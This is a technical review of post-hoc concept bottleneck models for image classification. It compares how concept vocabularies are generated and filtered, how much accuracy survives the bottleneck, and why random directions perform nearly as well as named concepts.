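Filtering does not guarantee a sensible list of concepts. In the filtered bird vocabularies, Debole and colleagues found "a Mohs hardness of 10" in the label-free one, "a trackpad or mouse" in VLG-CBM's, and a phrase about being named after the painter Grandma Moses in LaBo's. All three also contained birdsong or calls, which no photograph can show. In one of LaBo's own examples, the concept with the largest weight for the Barberton daisy states that the flower's scientific name is *Taraxacum officinale*. That is the dandelion's scientific name, and it is not something a picture can show. CLIP still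 returns a similarity score for any phrase, and the head can use that score if it is higher for some flowers than for others.

### Finding the directions before the names

A list written from class names alone takes no account of what a particular backbone can tell apart. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, therefore start with the backbone and look for names afterwards. Their method, PCBM-ReD, has five steps:

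1. They train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image vectors. This is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions and rewrites each vector as a weighted sum of a few of them.
2. For each direction, they collect the images with the largest weights. Llama-3.2-Vision, a model that takes both images and text, says what is in each image and describes the visual features that led to its answer. The language model DeepSeek-V3 then condenses the descriptions into candidate concepts.
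3. DeepSeek-V3 rates each candidate from 1 to 10, with instructions to give high marks only to concepts that people can see, that separate the classes, and that are not shortcuts such as the background. In their illustration, "white bellies" gets 8 for bird recognition and "aquatic environment" gets 3. Low-scoring concepts are dropped.
4. An algorithm adds concepts one at a time. It always picks the one whose text vector, combined with those already chosen, best rebuilds the vectors of a sample of images. It skips any concept that is just a combination of earlier ones.
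5. For a new image, another algorithm finds a small number of concepts whose text vectors approximately add up to the image's vector. The amounts are the concept scores. The remainder is thrown away, and a linear head works from the rebuilt vector.

In the zebra example, this last step would give scores of 1 and 1 if it could use both concepts, because those amounts rebuild (2, 1, 0). The overlap between the two vectors would no longer count twice. Gong and colleagues also apply sparsity to the concepts used for each image instead of to the table of weights between concepts and classes, which can be full.

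The directions that the autoencoder finds are used only to suggest names, and the final bottleneck uses CLIP's text vectors for those names. If a name misses what a direction encodes, that information is lost unless another concept covers it. Gong and colleagues accept that general-purpose models may not be able to describe images such as skin tumours precisely enough.

Their comparisons suggest that starting from the backbone helps. Using the same selection algorithm throughout, they got higher accuracy with their own concepts than with concepts from a language model or from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. Taking concepts from a different image network lowered accuracy. Accuracy nearly levelled off at 300 concepts, regardless of the number of classes, whereas LaBo adds 50 concepts for each class.

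The error-driven search in *AnyBottle* also starts from a pool of unnamed candidates, such as the directions of a sparse autoencoder. It considers only the cases where the bottleneck disagrees with an unrestricted classifier trained on the same backbone. Training makes the first few concepts on the list usable without the rest, so the model can classify an easy input with a few concepts and use more for a hard one. Moving to a new field requires only a different backbone and pool. The candidates still need descriptions that people can read, which the search doesn't provide.

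### What people still decide

Every method uses class labels for the task to fit its head. The table shows what else people contribute.

| Method | Names | Concept labels | Filters | Size of the set | Form of the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues, with pictures | Experts or an existing labelled collection | 50 pairs of pictures per concept | None | Set by the collection, for example 8 or 170 | Sparse linear |
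| Yuksekgonul and colleagues, with CLIP | ConceptNet, through five chosen relations | None | The choice of relations | Set by the database, for example 206 | Sparse linear |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | Three prompts with two worked examples each | None; CLIP supplies scores | Five cut-offs | What the filters leave, from 128 to 4,505 | Sparse linear, 25–35 weights per class |
| Yang and colleagues | Five prompt templates, some adapted to the dataset | None; CLIP supplies scores | 500 hand-split sentences, rules for class names, two selection weights | 50 per class | Linear, positive weights, starting values from GPT-3's proposals |
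| *VLG-CBM* | Prompts to a language model | None; an object detector supplies them | Confidence required of the detector | What the filters leave | Sparse linear |
| Gong and colleagues | Prompts to two models, based on the backbone's directions | None; CLIP's vectors supply scores | Criteria for the 1–10 rating | A preset maximum | Linear, few concepts per image |

The column for labels is nearly empty after the first row, which means much less labelling work. The other columns still have entries because people no longer write the concepts themselves but do write the rules for what may count as one. Oikarinen and colleagues, for instance, ask GPT-3 for superclasses, then apply a filter with a similarity cut-off of 0.85. The filter deletes "animal" for being too similar to "dog", although it is debatable whether "animal" helps to explain the answer "dog".

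Oikarinen and colleagues say that they chose their cut-offs mainly by trial and error, looking for the most useful and explainable models. Accuracy could hardly have guided them, since their CIFAR-10 model was right 86.26 per cent of the time with all five filters and 86.56 per cent with none. But someone looking at the unfiltered model could see that it gave a useless explanation for the class "automobile", because the three largest weights belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car".

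The bitter lesson is about search and learning, which improve with computation when there is a result to optimise, such as winning a game or recognising a word. Accuracy is a poor measure of whether a list of concepts makes sense to a reader, so more computation doesn't by itself produce better concept filters. The rating step in PCBM-ReD is meant to automate that judgement, though people still wrote the criteria. Thirty-nine volunteers found the method's explanations better with this step than without it.

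Fitting a concept layer takes little human input. Oikarinen and colleagues used the same worked examples for every dataset and changed only one of the five cut-offs, between 0.25 and 0.28. Going from 10 classes to 1,000 requires more calls to GPT-3 but almost no extra human work. The third premise of the reply to Sutton, that nobody has to specify the concept set by hand, is therefore close to true if it is about labour.

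Applying the method to a new field brings back more of the manual work. Yang and colleagues wrote new templates for a dataset of human actions, and had to add the word "flower" to flower names because GPT-3 treated "bishop of Llandaff" as a clergyman. For chest x-rays, *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses GPT-4o with a specially written prompt, a version of CLIP trained on medical images, a length limit of 50 characters and a different test for whether a concept is present. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) keeps the 30-character limit and the similarity cut-off of 0.9, which one group found by trial and error in 2023 and which have become something of a convention.

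Chance also affects which concepts are chosen. When Oikarinen and colleagues generated the ImageNet list a second time, they got 4,380 concepts instead of 4,523, and accuracy was 71.89 per cent, compared with an average of 71.95. Yet they report that the exact concepts and weights can be "pretty different", even if all are relevant. Two users could receive different explanations of the same photograph because GPT-3's output varies randomly.

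### Whether stronger language models write better lists

If concept lists improved with the language model that writes them, this part of the system would benefit from scale as well. Yang and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with four sizes of GPT-3, and also tried replacing GPT-3 with text that people had written:

| Source of the concepts | Accuracy, one image per class | Accuracy, all training data |
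|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 51.09% | 83.97% |
| GPT-3, 13 billion | 45.75% | 84.00% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 44.61% | 83.86% |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion | 43.12% | 83.96% |
| Wikipedia sentences | 48.76% | 84.07% |
| WordNet definitions | 49.37% | 83.93% |

With one labelled image per class, concepts from the largest language model score eight points higher than concepts from the smallest. Some of that gap may come from the head, because its starting weights depend on which concepts the language model proposed for each class. With all the data, the gap shrinks to a hundredth of a point, and concepts from a dictionary do about as well.

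Classification accuracy may be the wrong test of a list meant for people to read. Yang and colleagues found that the human-written concepts, taken from WordNet and Wikipedia, are closer to the class names in CLIP's space than GPT-3's are, so they may score well by paraphrasing those names. Annotators judged the GPT-3 concepts for ImageNet to be more accurate descriptions than the human-written ones, and fewer were invalid. These ratings are decent evidence that a language model can write a more readable list than one extracted from a reference work. But the annotators compared GPT-3's concepts with human text and not with those of smaller versions of GPT-3, so the ratings don't show that readability improves with model size.

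Comparing later methods doesn't settle the question either. PCBM-ReD uses newer models than LaBo and is more accurate, but Gong and colleagues also changed where the concepts come from and how they are selected and scored. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, from June 2026, still generates its vocabulary with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model from 2023.

The third premise therefore holds in a limited form. Language models make concept lists easy to produce, and these lists improve accuracy when labelled data is scarce, but there is no good evidence that the lists keep improving as the language models do. The near-equal results with full training data also suggest that a bottleneck's accuracy may depend very little on which concepts it contains.

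## How much of the pretrained model's accuracy survives?

The second premise of the reply to Sutton is that a pretrained model keeps its capability when a concept layer is added after training. Nearly all the evidence comes from image classification, where researchers compare accuracy with and without the concept layer. This comparison is informative only if both versions use the same backbone. On CIFAR-100, the loss was 18 percentage points in an early experiment and almost nothing in a recent one, but the experiments also differed in how many concepts the researchers allowed.

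### The first post-hoc bottlenecks

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested their method on six image collections. These are their results without a residual path:

| Collection | Original model | Bottleneck, labelled concepts | Bottleneck, CLIP text concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | 88.8% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (accuracy) | 70.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| CUB birds (accuracy) | 61.2% | 58.8% | not tested |
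| COCO-Stuff, 20 everyday objects (mean average precision) | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.755 |
| HAM10000 skin lesions (AUROC) | 0.963 | 0.947 | not tested |
| ISIC skin lesions (AUROC) | 0.821 | 0.736 | not tested |

Mean average precision is high when a model ranks the images that contain an object above those that don't. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen malignant lesion a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

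The claim of "without sacrificing model performance" holds up fairly well for the birds and for HAM10000. It clearly fails on CIFAR-100, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues say so, blaming a concept set that is too crude for 100 categories. They describe the results on every other collection as comparable to the original model, and say that on ISIC the bottleneck matches it with only eight concepts. That is generous. CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by 11 points, and the ISIC loss looks small only because AUROC starts at 0.5. The share of the original model's advantage over guessing that survives on ISIC is

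(0.736 − 0.5) / (0.821 − 0.5) = 0.74

On CIFAR-100, where guessing is right 1 per cent of the time, the share is (0.520 − 0.01) / (0.701 − 0.01), which is also 0.74. By this measure the bottleneck lost as much on ISIC as on CIFAR-100, where its designers concede a failure. Their claim about performance really applies to the version with a residual path, which brought accuracy on CIFAR-100 back up to 68.0 per cent.

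The backbone matters too. For the birds and HAM10000, the original model had already been trained on the same task, which tends to make the classes easy to separate in its activations. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and COCO-Stuff, the backbone was CLIP's image network, which is much closer to the general pretraining that the reply to Sutton relies on. Two of those three datasets show large losses in accuracy.

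In *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues repeated the original experiments and were generally able to reproduce the claims that the method preserves performance and needs no labelled concepts. They also tested sound classification with AudioCLIP, which extends CLIP to audio. On UrbanSound8K, a collection of city noises, accuracy fell from 61.3 per cent to 55.8 with text concepts and to 41.1 with labelled ones. On ESC-50, which has 50 kinds of sound, it fell from 67.0 per cent to 28.0 with text concepts and to 40.0 with labelled ones. Midavaine and colleagues conclude that the audio experiments support the original claim, but the ESC-50 figures seem inconsistent with that conclusion. Some of the ESC-50 loss may be due to poor fitting, because even with a residual path, which uses the backbone's activations directly,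 accuracy reached only 41 per cent.

### Separating the cost of concepts from the cost of sparsity

A sparse head can lower accuracy whether or not the units have names. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore added a second baseline, a sparse head applied directly to the backbone's activations. Like the head in their bottleneck, it has 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. Places365, one of the datasets in their results, contains images of scenes such as mountains and kitchens.

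| Collection | Backbone trained on | Unrestricted head | Sparse head, no concepts | Label-free bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP's images and text | 88.80% | 82.96% | 86.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP's images and text | 70.10% | 58.34% | 65.13% |
| Places365 | ImageNet | 48.56% | 38.46% | 43.68% |
| CUB | CUB | 76.70% | 75.96% | 74.31% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 76.13% | 74.35% | 71.95% |

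The bottleneck loses between 2.4 and 5.0 points of accuracy compared with the unrestricted head. On ImageNet, it makes about 17 per cent more mistakes than the original network. The ImageNet result was nevertheless an advance, since a year earlier Yuksekgonul and colleagues had called it an open question whether human-constructed bottlenecks could handle a task of that size.

Oikarinen and colleagues prefer the comparison with the sparse head, and take the similar accuracies as a sign that the concept layer itself does not reduce accuracy. The table is less reassuring, because the bottleneck beats the sparse head on the three datasets where the backbone had been trained on something else but loses to it on the two where it had been trained on the task.

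The likely reason is that each concept score is a weighted sum of all the backbone's activations, so a class with 30 concept weights can draw on every activation, while a class in the sparse baseline can use only 30. This limit severely handicaps the baseline when the activations don't already line up with the classes. On ImageNet and CUB they do, so the limit has little effect, and using concepts lowers accuracy by another 1.7 to 2.4 points beyond the loss from sparsity. The second baseline is therefore useful, but it can't show that using concepts leaves accuracy intact.

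### The best recent results

Gong and colleagues report the smallest losses. Over 11 datasets, with a large CLIP backbone, PCBM-ReD averaged 86.97 per cent accuracy, compared with 87.38 for a linear probe. It slightly beat the probe on ImageNet (84.48 per cent to 83.90) and on the bird dataset (84.80 to 84.54). Its biggest losses, just under two points, were on skin tumours and satellite images.

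A model restricted to concepts could beat a linear probe on the full activations. The probe can represent any linear classifier on those activations, but training may not find the best one. Some of what PCBM-ReD discards from each image's vector may be noise. Its head also starts from CLIP's text vectors for the class names, which are a good first guess.

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result under stricter conditions in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*. They also begin with a sparse autoencoder, but they train it on the activations of the backbone they want to explain, so they don't need CLIP. For each direction it finds, they show GPT-4.1 ten images that activate the direction strongly and ten that don't, and ask for a short name. Because the name is only a guess at what the direction encodes, they then have GPT-4.1 label the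 concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images, and train the concept projection on those labels. Naming and labelling cost about 16 US cents per concept, or a little over $400 for the 2,648 concepts they used on ImageNet.

They compare methods at the same explanation length, which they call the number of contributing concepts, or NCC. For one image and one class, they multiply each concept score by its weight, ignore the signs, and count how many of the largest products are needed to reach 95 per cent of the total. In the zebra example earlier, stripes contributed 2 and hooves 0.75. Stripes make up only 73 per cent of the total, so both concepts are needed and the count is 2. NCC is the average of this count over all images and classes. At an NCC of 5, about five concepts account for nearly all of a score.

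| Collection | Original model | Label-free bottleneck, NCC = 5 | De Santis method, NCC = 5 | De Santis method, average for NCC from 5 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 76.67% | 58.08% | 73.70% | 74.18% |
| ISIC 2018 skin lesions | 79.37% | 61.44% | 72.75% | 75.51% |
| ImageNet | 76.15% | 62.20% | 72.18% | 73.64% |

With about five concepts per explanation, the new method loses three points of accuracy on the birds and four on ImageNet. On skin lesions it loses more than six, or about a third more mistakes. Some kinds of lesion are rare in that dataset, but the loss is still five points when every kind counts equally. In MIT's *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (2026), Antonio De Santis says, "Black-box models that are not interpretable still outperform ours." *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) also lists the accuracy gap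 among the approach's fundamental limitations.

These findings don't contradict those of Gong and colleagues, who limit the number of concepts used for each image but let every concept have a weight for every class and don't fix NCC. Together, the results suggest that a post-hoc bottleneck can come very close to its backbone's accuracy if its explanations can be long, but loses several points if they have to be short.

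### Why the loss varies between tasks

A linear classifier that separates malignant from benign lesions needs only one direction in activation space. A combination of eight well-chosen concept vectors can often approximate that direction, which helps explain the good result on HAM10000. Separating 100 classes can take up to 99 independent directions. The 170 labelled concepts for CIFAR-100 exceed that number, but they also have to distinguish the classes. CIFAR-100 has separate classes for maple and oak, and listed concepts such as snow, stripes and blurriness do little to tell them apart.

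The CLIP network that Yuksekgonul and colleagues used produces vectors of 1,024 numbers. The scores of 170 concepts can capture at most 170 of those dimensions, and the head receives no information from the rest. If the concept vectors span all the directions that a linear probe uses to separate the classes, a bottleneck with an unrestricted head can match the probe exactly. Otherwise the bottleneck may lose accuracy, and a better classifier on top won't help.

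A designer can reduce this loss by picking concepts that suit the task. Switching from the general collection of labelled pictures to ConceptNet terms raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by more than five points. Adding more concepts also helps. Once there are as many independent concept vectors as activations, the projection loses no information, whatever the concepts are called, and De Santis and colleagues cite work in which even random words then do about as well as sensible ones. The label-free bottleneck for ImageNet had 4,505 concepts on a backbone with 2,048 activations, so its four-point loss probably wasn't due to a shortage of concepts and is more likely due to the sparse head.

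A concept set's completeness depends on the data as well as the task. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used the same backbone and eight concepts to predict malignancy on HAM10000 and ISIC, but AUROC fell by 0.016 on HAM10000 and by 0.085 on ISIC. A hospital would therefore have to check a concept set on its own patients, even if the set had proved adequate on others.

### Why the published figures don't line up

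On CIFAR-100, with CLIP's smaller image network and a baseline accuracy of 70.1 per cent, the published bottlenecks score 52.0 with labelled pictures, 60.0 with ConceptNet terms, 65.1 with GPT-3's concepts and 70.0 with PCBM-ReD. Some of this rise over four years is surely progress, but the first three used 170, 527 and 824 concepts respectively, and the heads differ in how many weights they may use. A larger vocabulary and a denser head both raise accuracy without making any concept more meaningful.

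The label-free method's accuracy depends heavily on the settings. On ImageNet it scored 71.95 per cent in the experiments of Oikarinen and colleagues, but 62.20 per cent when De Santis and colleagues held it to an NCC of 5. The unrestricted baselines in the two papers are almost identical, at 76.13 and 76.15 per cent. At equal length of explanation, the new method's 72.18 per cent is ten points higher than the label-free method's score. Comparing it with the older 71.95 instead would suggest that three years of work had gained only a quarter of a point.

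It is hard to fix the number of concepts when comparing methods. Srivastava and colleagues, who built VLG-CBM, proposed using the same average number of non-zero weights per class. De Santis and colleagues object that this penalises tasks with few classes. With three classes and five weights each, the model can use at most 15 concepts, even though pictures of the same class can look quite different. ImageNet's pineapples, for instance, can be growing in a field or peeled. NCC allows a large vocabulary as long as each explanation is short.

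Yuksekgonul and colleagues report 61.2 per cent accuracy for their bird model before adding concepts, and Oikarinen and colleagues report 76.7, though both describe a ResNet-18 trained on CUB from the same public repository. This 15-point gap is larger than either group's loss from adding concepts, so only comparisons within each paper are safe. Oikarinen and colleagues also list Yuksekgonul and colleagues' method at 43.2 per cent on CIFAR-100 with labelled concepts, not the published 52.0, perhaps because they took the figure from an earlier version of the paper.

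### Whether the gap grows with the backbone

Under Sutton's argument, a constant loss of a few points is much less worrying than a loss that grows with every generation of models. None of these papers was designed to test whether the loss grows, but Gong and colleagues ran PCBM-ReD on a weaker and a stronger CLIP backbone, and the two sets of results share three datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the birds. With the weaker backbone, the linear probe averaged 77.01 per cent across the three and the bottleneck averaged 76.88. With the stronger one, both averaged 90.04.

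The bottleneck kept up when the backbone improved by 13 points, which is the best evidence here for the second premise. But this evidence comes from only two backbones in one family and one method, and that method sets no fixed limit on NCC. Nobody has shown that the gap stays level when explanations are limited to five concepts, which is where a fixed human vocabulary would be most likely to hold back a better backbone.

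### One task is a small part of a model's capability

All of these figures measure how often a model picks the right answer from a fixed list, but a foundation model can do much more. Given a photograph of a bird, CLIP's vector can help find similar pictures, match a caption, or identify the kind of branch the bird is sitting on, without having been trained for those particular tasks. A bottleneck fitted to 200 bird species can only return one of those species. Its concept scores cover only the listed bird attributes, and the head discards the rest.

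The backbone is frozen, so it loses nothing and anyone can still use it directly, but its answers then come without concepts. A developer who wants readable reasons for ten tasks has to fit ten bottlenecks, and a request that nobody anticipated has no bottleneck. The ImageNet experiment measures how well one use of the model survives, so it would be wrong, even as a rough description, to say that a four-point loss leaves "96 per cent of the capability".

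*Discover-then-Name* (2024) proposes a concept layer that doesn't depend on the task. The method uses a sparse autoencoder to find directions in CLIP's image vectors, names them from a large vocabulary, and only then trains a classifier on top, so several tasks can share one set of concepts. In the comparison by Gong and colleagues, it came within 1.2 points of the linear probe on CIFAR-10, 2.6 on CIFAR-100 and 3.8 on the birds. The accuracy loss is larger when explanations are short. With the same kind of CLIP backbone and an NCC of 5, De Santis and colleagues measured only 38 per cent accuracy on the birds, and they suggest that a few generic concepts may not be enough to identify a class. *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that matching names to directions more closely made the explanations easier to interpret but slightly lowered accuracy.

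PCBM-ReD keeps some of CLIP's ability to classify without training examples. Because it rebuilds an image's vector from concept vectors, one can compare the rebuilt vector with the text vectors of any class names, as with the original. Gong and colleagues did this on their 11 datasets and got an average accuracy of 69.73 per cent, against 69.69 for CLIP. This is an advance on a head that can choose only among the 200 classes it was trained on. However, they choose the concepts for a particular kind of task, and they don't report how well a bottleneck with bird concepts classifies aircraft.

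### What a fair test would measure

The concept set should be fixed before anyone chooses the tasks. Researchers would then measure the same concept layer on many tasks, including some that its designers didn't have in mind and some that aren't classification, such as finding an image from a description. Each result needs the same backbone without the concept layer as its baseline. Linear probing is the right baseline for isolating the effect of the concepts. Gong and colleagues call their linear probe an end-to-end model, but its backbone is frozen, and retraining the whole network for a task often gives higher accuracy. A developer who uses a bottleneck also gives up the option of retraining, so the test should report the retrained network's accuracy too.

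The test should plot accuracy against explanation length and state the vocabulary size, since a single figure can hide a ten-point difference. For tasks like diagnosis, it should also report accuracy on rare classes separately, because the average can stay high while a model gets worse at spotting an uncommon disease. It should include several backbones from the same family, from small to very large, trained in the same way. If the accuracy loss at five concepts is about the same for the largest and smallest backbones, the second premise holds despite the objection from the bitter lesson. If the loss grows with backbone size, post-hoc bottlenecks have the same problem as trained-in ones, though it appears later.

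## Why do meaningless concepts work almost as well as named ones?

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested whether the concepts explain why a bottleneck keeps most of its backbone's accuracy. They kept the layer but pointed each of its units in a random direction with no meaning. Bottlenecks with real concept sets did only slightly better than these.

### The random control

They replaced the concept projection with a K-by-d table of random numbers. They drew every entry from a normal distribution and scaled each row to length 1, so no picture or word influenced the rows' directions. They then froze the table along with the backbone and trained only the head, the usual linear layer with an elastic-net penalty.

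On CIFAR-100, with CLIP's image network as the backbone, accuracy rose with the number of random directions and approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. Schmalwasser and colleagues also built bottlenecks from real concepts. Some used concepts learned from Broden's labelled pictures, and others used CLIP's similarities or an object detector, with names from sources such as ConceptNet and GPT-3.5. These bottlenecks were only marginally more accurate than random ones of the same size. Results were similar on CIFAR-10, the bird dataset and Elements.

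The researchers also trained a second linear layer to rebuild the backbone's activations from the random scores. Its error fell as they added directions, so the meaningless layer preserved more of what the backbone had computed.

A reproduction study by Midavaine and colleagues had already found that random concept vectors can perform well, and the 2026 experiment follows its set-up. Yan and colleagues reported a similar result for words in 2023. As *VLG-CBM* describes it, a randomly selected set of concepts approached the accuracy of a carefully chosen one as the number of concepts grew. According to De Santis and colleagues, about half as many concepts as activations can be enough for this if the head is dense, meaning that it can use every concept for every class.

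In a similar result from 2023, known as WaffleCLIP, Roth and colleagues found that CLIP classified images about as well with random words and characters as with meaningful descriptions. This result needs a different explanation because they used CLIP without further training, so there was no head that could have learned to exploit the random text. It casts doubt on how much CLIP uses the meaning of a description, whereas the random control shows what a trained head can do with meaningless scores.

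### How a head can undo the projection

Two activations and two scores are enough to show the cause. Let the random projection be

P = [[1, 2], [3, −1]]

so the first score is the first activation plus twice the second, and the second score is three times the first activation minus the second. For an image with the activations (2, 1), the scores are

first score = 1×2 + 2×1 = 4

second score = 3×2 − 1×1 = 5

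Neither number means anything to a person. But they give two equations in two unknowns, and solving those returns the activations:

first activation = (4 + 2×5) / 7 = 2

second activation = (3×4 − 5) / 7 = 1

The head doesn't need a separate step for this. Suppose a linear classifier on the original activations computes the total for "crow" as the first activation plus three times the second, which is 5 for this image. A head with a weight of 10/7 on the first score and −1/7 on the second gets the same total, (10×4 − 5)/7 = 5, and its total will match the original classifier's on every other image too. Training the head to give the right answers leads to these weights or to others that do as well, so nobody has to work them out.

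If the first score is called "yellow belly" and the second "hooked beak", a reader would see that the yellow belly added 5.7 points to "crow" and the hooked beak took away 0.7. Swapping the two labels would reverse the explanation without changing any answer.

Real backbones have hundreds or thousands of activations, often more than the bottleneck has concepts. Inversion can still work if the activations vary together. Suppose the network has a third activation that always equals the sum of the other two, so the image above has activations (2, 1, 3). The activation vectors then all lie in a plane, and the same two scores are still enough to recover them, since the first two activations can be added to get the third.

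Schmalwasser and colleagues give the general version. If the activations lie in an m-dimensional subspace, each list of activations a can be written as Uz, where U is a fixed table with d rows and m columns, and z is a list of m numbers. The scores are then

c = Pa = (PU)z

The table PU has K rows and m columns. If P is random and K is at least m, then with probability 1 no column of PU is a combination of the others, and only one z fits the scores. It is z = (PU)†c, where † marks the pseudoinverse, which plays the part of an inverse for a table that isn't square. Multiplying z by U gives back the activations. If the original classifier has the weights W, a head with the weights

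W U (PU)†

reproduces its totals exactly, for every image.

This argument requires only that P not collapse any of the m dimensions. A projection built from named concepts usually meets that condition too, if the list includes enough concepts that aren't near-duplicates. A head on top of named concepts can therefore also work without depending on their meaning.

### Getting by with fewer directions

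A classifier can be accurate without recovering the activations exactly, as long as images that were far apart stay far apart. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, published in 1984, shows that random projections can approximately preserve distances. If N points in a high-dimensional space are projected onto K random directions, and K is large enough, then with high probability every distance between two points, after rescaling, stays within a chosen percentage of its original value. The required K is proportional to the logarithm of N, so squaring the number of points only doubles it, and it doesn't depend on the original number of dimensions.

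A single random direction may lie along the arrow from one point to another or across it, so one score reveals little about the arrow's length. But the average of the squared scores over many random directions is close to a fixed multiple of the squared length, and it gets closer as the number of directions grows. Random directions work well because nobody chose them, so they don't all miss the same part of the space. Named concepts may all miss the same part. For example, a list with forty phrases about plumage covers some directions many times and may leave out others.

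The lemma applies to a fixed set of points, such as the training images, and gives no guarantee for new images. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore use a version for manifolds, which are smooth surfaces that can curve through a larger space. Several studies suggest that a network's activations lie on or near a manifold with far fewer than d dimensions. The number of random directions needed then grows in proportion to the manifold's dimension but only with the logarithm of d, and the guarantee covers every point on the manifold, including those from new images. A sharply curved manifold requires more directions, and undoing the projection may then need a non-linear head. Schmalwasser and colleagues acknowledge that the manifold assumption may fail in some settings.

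In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava and colleagues prove a result that doesn't rely on manifolds. They take any linear classifier on the d activations, with weights w, and ask how closely a linear head on k random scores can match its output. On average over random projections, the best head has a squared error of at most

λ × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖²

if k is less than d, and no error at all if k is d or more. Here λ is the variance of the activations along the direction in which they vary most. For the CLIP network with 1,024 activations, the factor in brackets is 0.83 with 170 random scores, 0.5 with 512, and 0 with 1,024. This is an upper limit on the error in a class's total. Accuracy can hold up better than the formula suggests, because the model's answer changes only if the error puts a different class on top.

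### What high accuracy is evidence of

With many concepts and a dense head, a concept layer can keep the backbone's accuracy because it removes no information from the activations. The label-free bottleneck for ImageNet had more than twice as many concepts as activations, so a random table of the same shape, with an unrestricted head, could reproduce any linear classifier on that backbone. The second premise of the reply to Sutton, that the layer preserves capability, is then true regardless of whether the concepts mean anything to humans. This doesn't support the fourth premise, that the concepts constrain the model. The answer still depends only on the scores, but that doesn't restrict the model if the scores contain all the information in the activations.

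The control can also help explain a poor result. Yuksekgonul and colleagues attributed their drop in accuracy on CIFAR-100 to a crude concept set, and that may be part of the reason. But if 170 random directions do nearly as well as their 170 labelled concepts, much of the drop probably comes from using only 170 directions, and 170 better concepts might not have prevented it.

The argument is weaker for very short lists, such as the eight concepts for skin lesions. Eight random directions in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions would usually capture little of the direction that separates malignant from benign, so a good result with eight named concepts is better evidence that the concepts matter. But if the backbone was already trained on the same lesions, its activations may vary along only a few dimensions, and a handful of random directions could then work as well. Testing this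 would require running the control with random directions.

### Limiting how many concepts a decision may use

Inverting a projection generally takes a weight on every score. In the crow example, a head restricted to one of the two scores could not have matched the original classifier. This suggests a remedy, which is to let each class use only a few concepts. Srivastava and colleagues measure this with the number of effective concepts, or NEC:

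NEC = (number of non-zero weights in the head) / (number of classes)

NEC is the average number of non-zero weights per class, so a two-class head with three for one class and seven for the other has an NEC of 5. To reach a chosen NEC, VLG-CBM starts training with a penalty so strong that nearly all the weights are zero, then relaxes it step by step. It keeps the head whose NEC is nearest the target and deletes that head's smallest weights until the NEC matches exactly. The paper recommends comparing methods at an NEC of 5, since a person can easily check five concepts.

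When a head is trained without a limit on how many concepts it uses, showing the user only the five largest weights can leave out much of what decided the answer. Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each bird species. This changed the label-free bottleneck's answer on 49 per cent of the images and LaBo's on 81 per cent. In their own model, trained with an NEC of 5, only 0.12 per cent of the answers changed.

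The table gives their accuracies at an NEC of 5, with random directions as the control. LaBo works only with CLIP. It has no sparse head, so the researchers added one.

| Images and backbone | Random directions | Label-free bottleneck | LaBo | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.55% | 84.05% | 78.69% | 88.55% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.52% | 56.52% | 44.82% | 65.73% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.04% | 52.88% | 24.27% | 59.74% |
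| CUB, CLIP | 25.37% | 31.35% | 41.97% | 60.38% |
| ImageNet, network trained on ImageNet | 41.49% | 60.30% | not applicable | 73.15% |
| CUB, network trained on CUB | 68.91% | 53.51% | not applicable | 75.79% |

In most rows, the sparsity limit accounts for the gap between named and random concepts. On CIFAR-100, the label-free bottleneck leads the random one by 27 points. The random layer has 1,024 units for 1,024 activations, so it loses no information, and only the sparse head lowers its accuracy. Five random directions rarely combine into something close to the direction that picks out maple trees, whereas five concepts chosen with trees in mind might.

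Named concepts have less of an advantage over random directions when each class can use more weights. On ImageNet, with the network also trained on ImageNet, the label-free bottleneck beats random directions by 19 points at an NEC of 5, but by only 6 on average over six settings from 5 to 30. The main results of Oikarinen and colleagues use 25 to 35 weights per class, where the advantage is smaller.

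The last row of the table suggests that the remedy doesn't always work. On the bird network, a bottleneck with random directions is right 69 per cent of the time with five weights per class, 15 percentage points more than the label-free bottleneck. Srivastava and colleagues take the low accuracy of random directions at an NEC of 5 as a sign that the limit controls unintended information, but here the accuracy isn't low. This is probably because a network trained on these 200 species has already gathered the images of each species into a tight cluster. Even a random direction then gives some species unusually high or low scores, and training can pick five directions that distinguish a crow from other birds. The ImageNet network had also been trained on its own task, but random directions did much worse there, perhaps because five scores have to distinguish each class from 999 others.

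Comparing methods at a fixed NEC can also put those with a dense head at a disadvantage. Yan and colleagues' LM4CV keeps the whole concept list short and lets every class use all of it. To bring its NEC down to 5, Srivastava and colleagues had to give it only five concepts for all 200 bird species. With the CLIP backbone, it identified 3.6 per cent of the birds, far below the 25.4 per cent for random directions. That result shows how little five concepts can do for 200 species, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the method's concepts were well chosen.

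### Random words under the same limit

VLG-CBM has the best accuracy in every row. De Santis and colleagues tested on the birds whether this means its concepts carry real meaning, by replacing every concept name with nonsense. They drew ordinary English words of three to eight letters at random and put "bird" in front, as in "bird pizza". The prefix made the object detector more likely to find something to mark. They then ran the rest of the VLG-CBM procedure unchanged.

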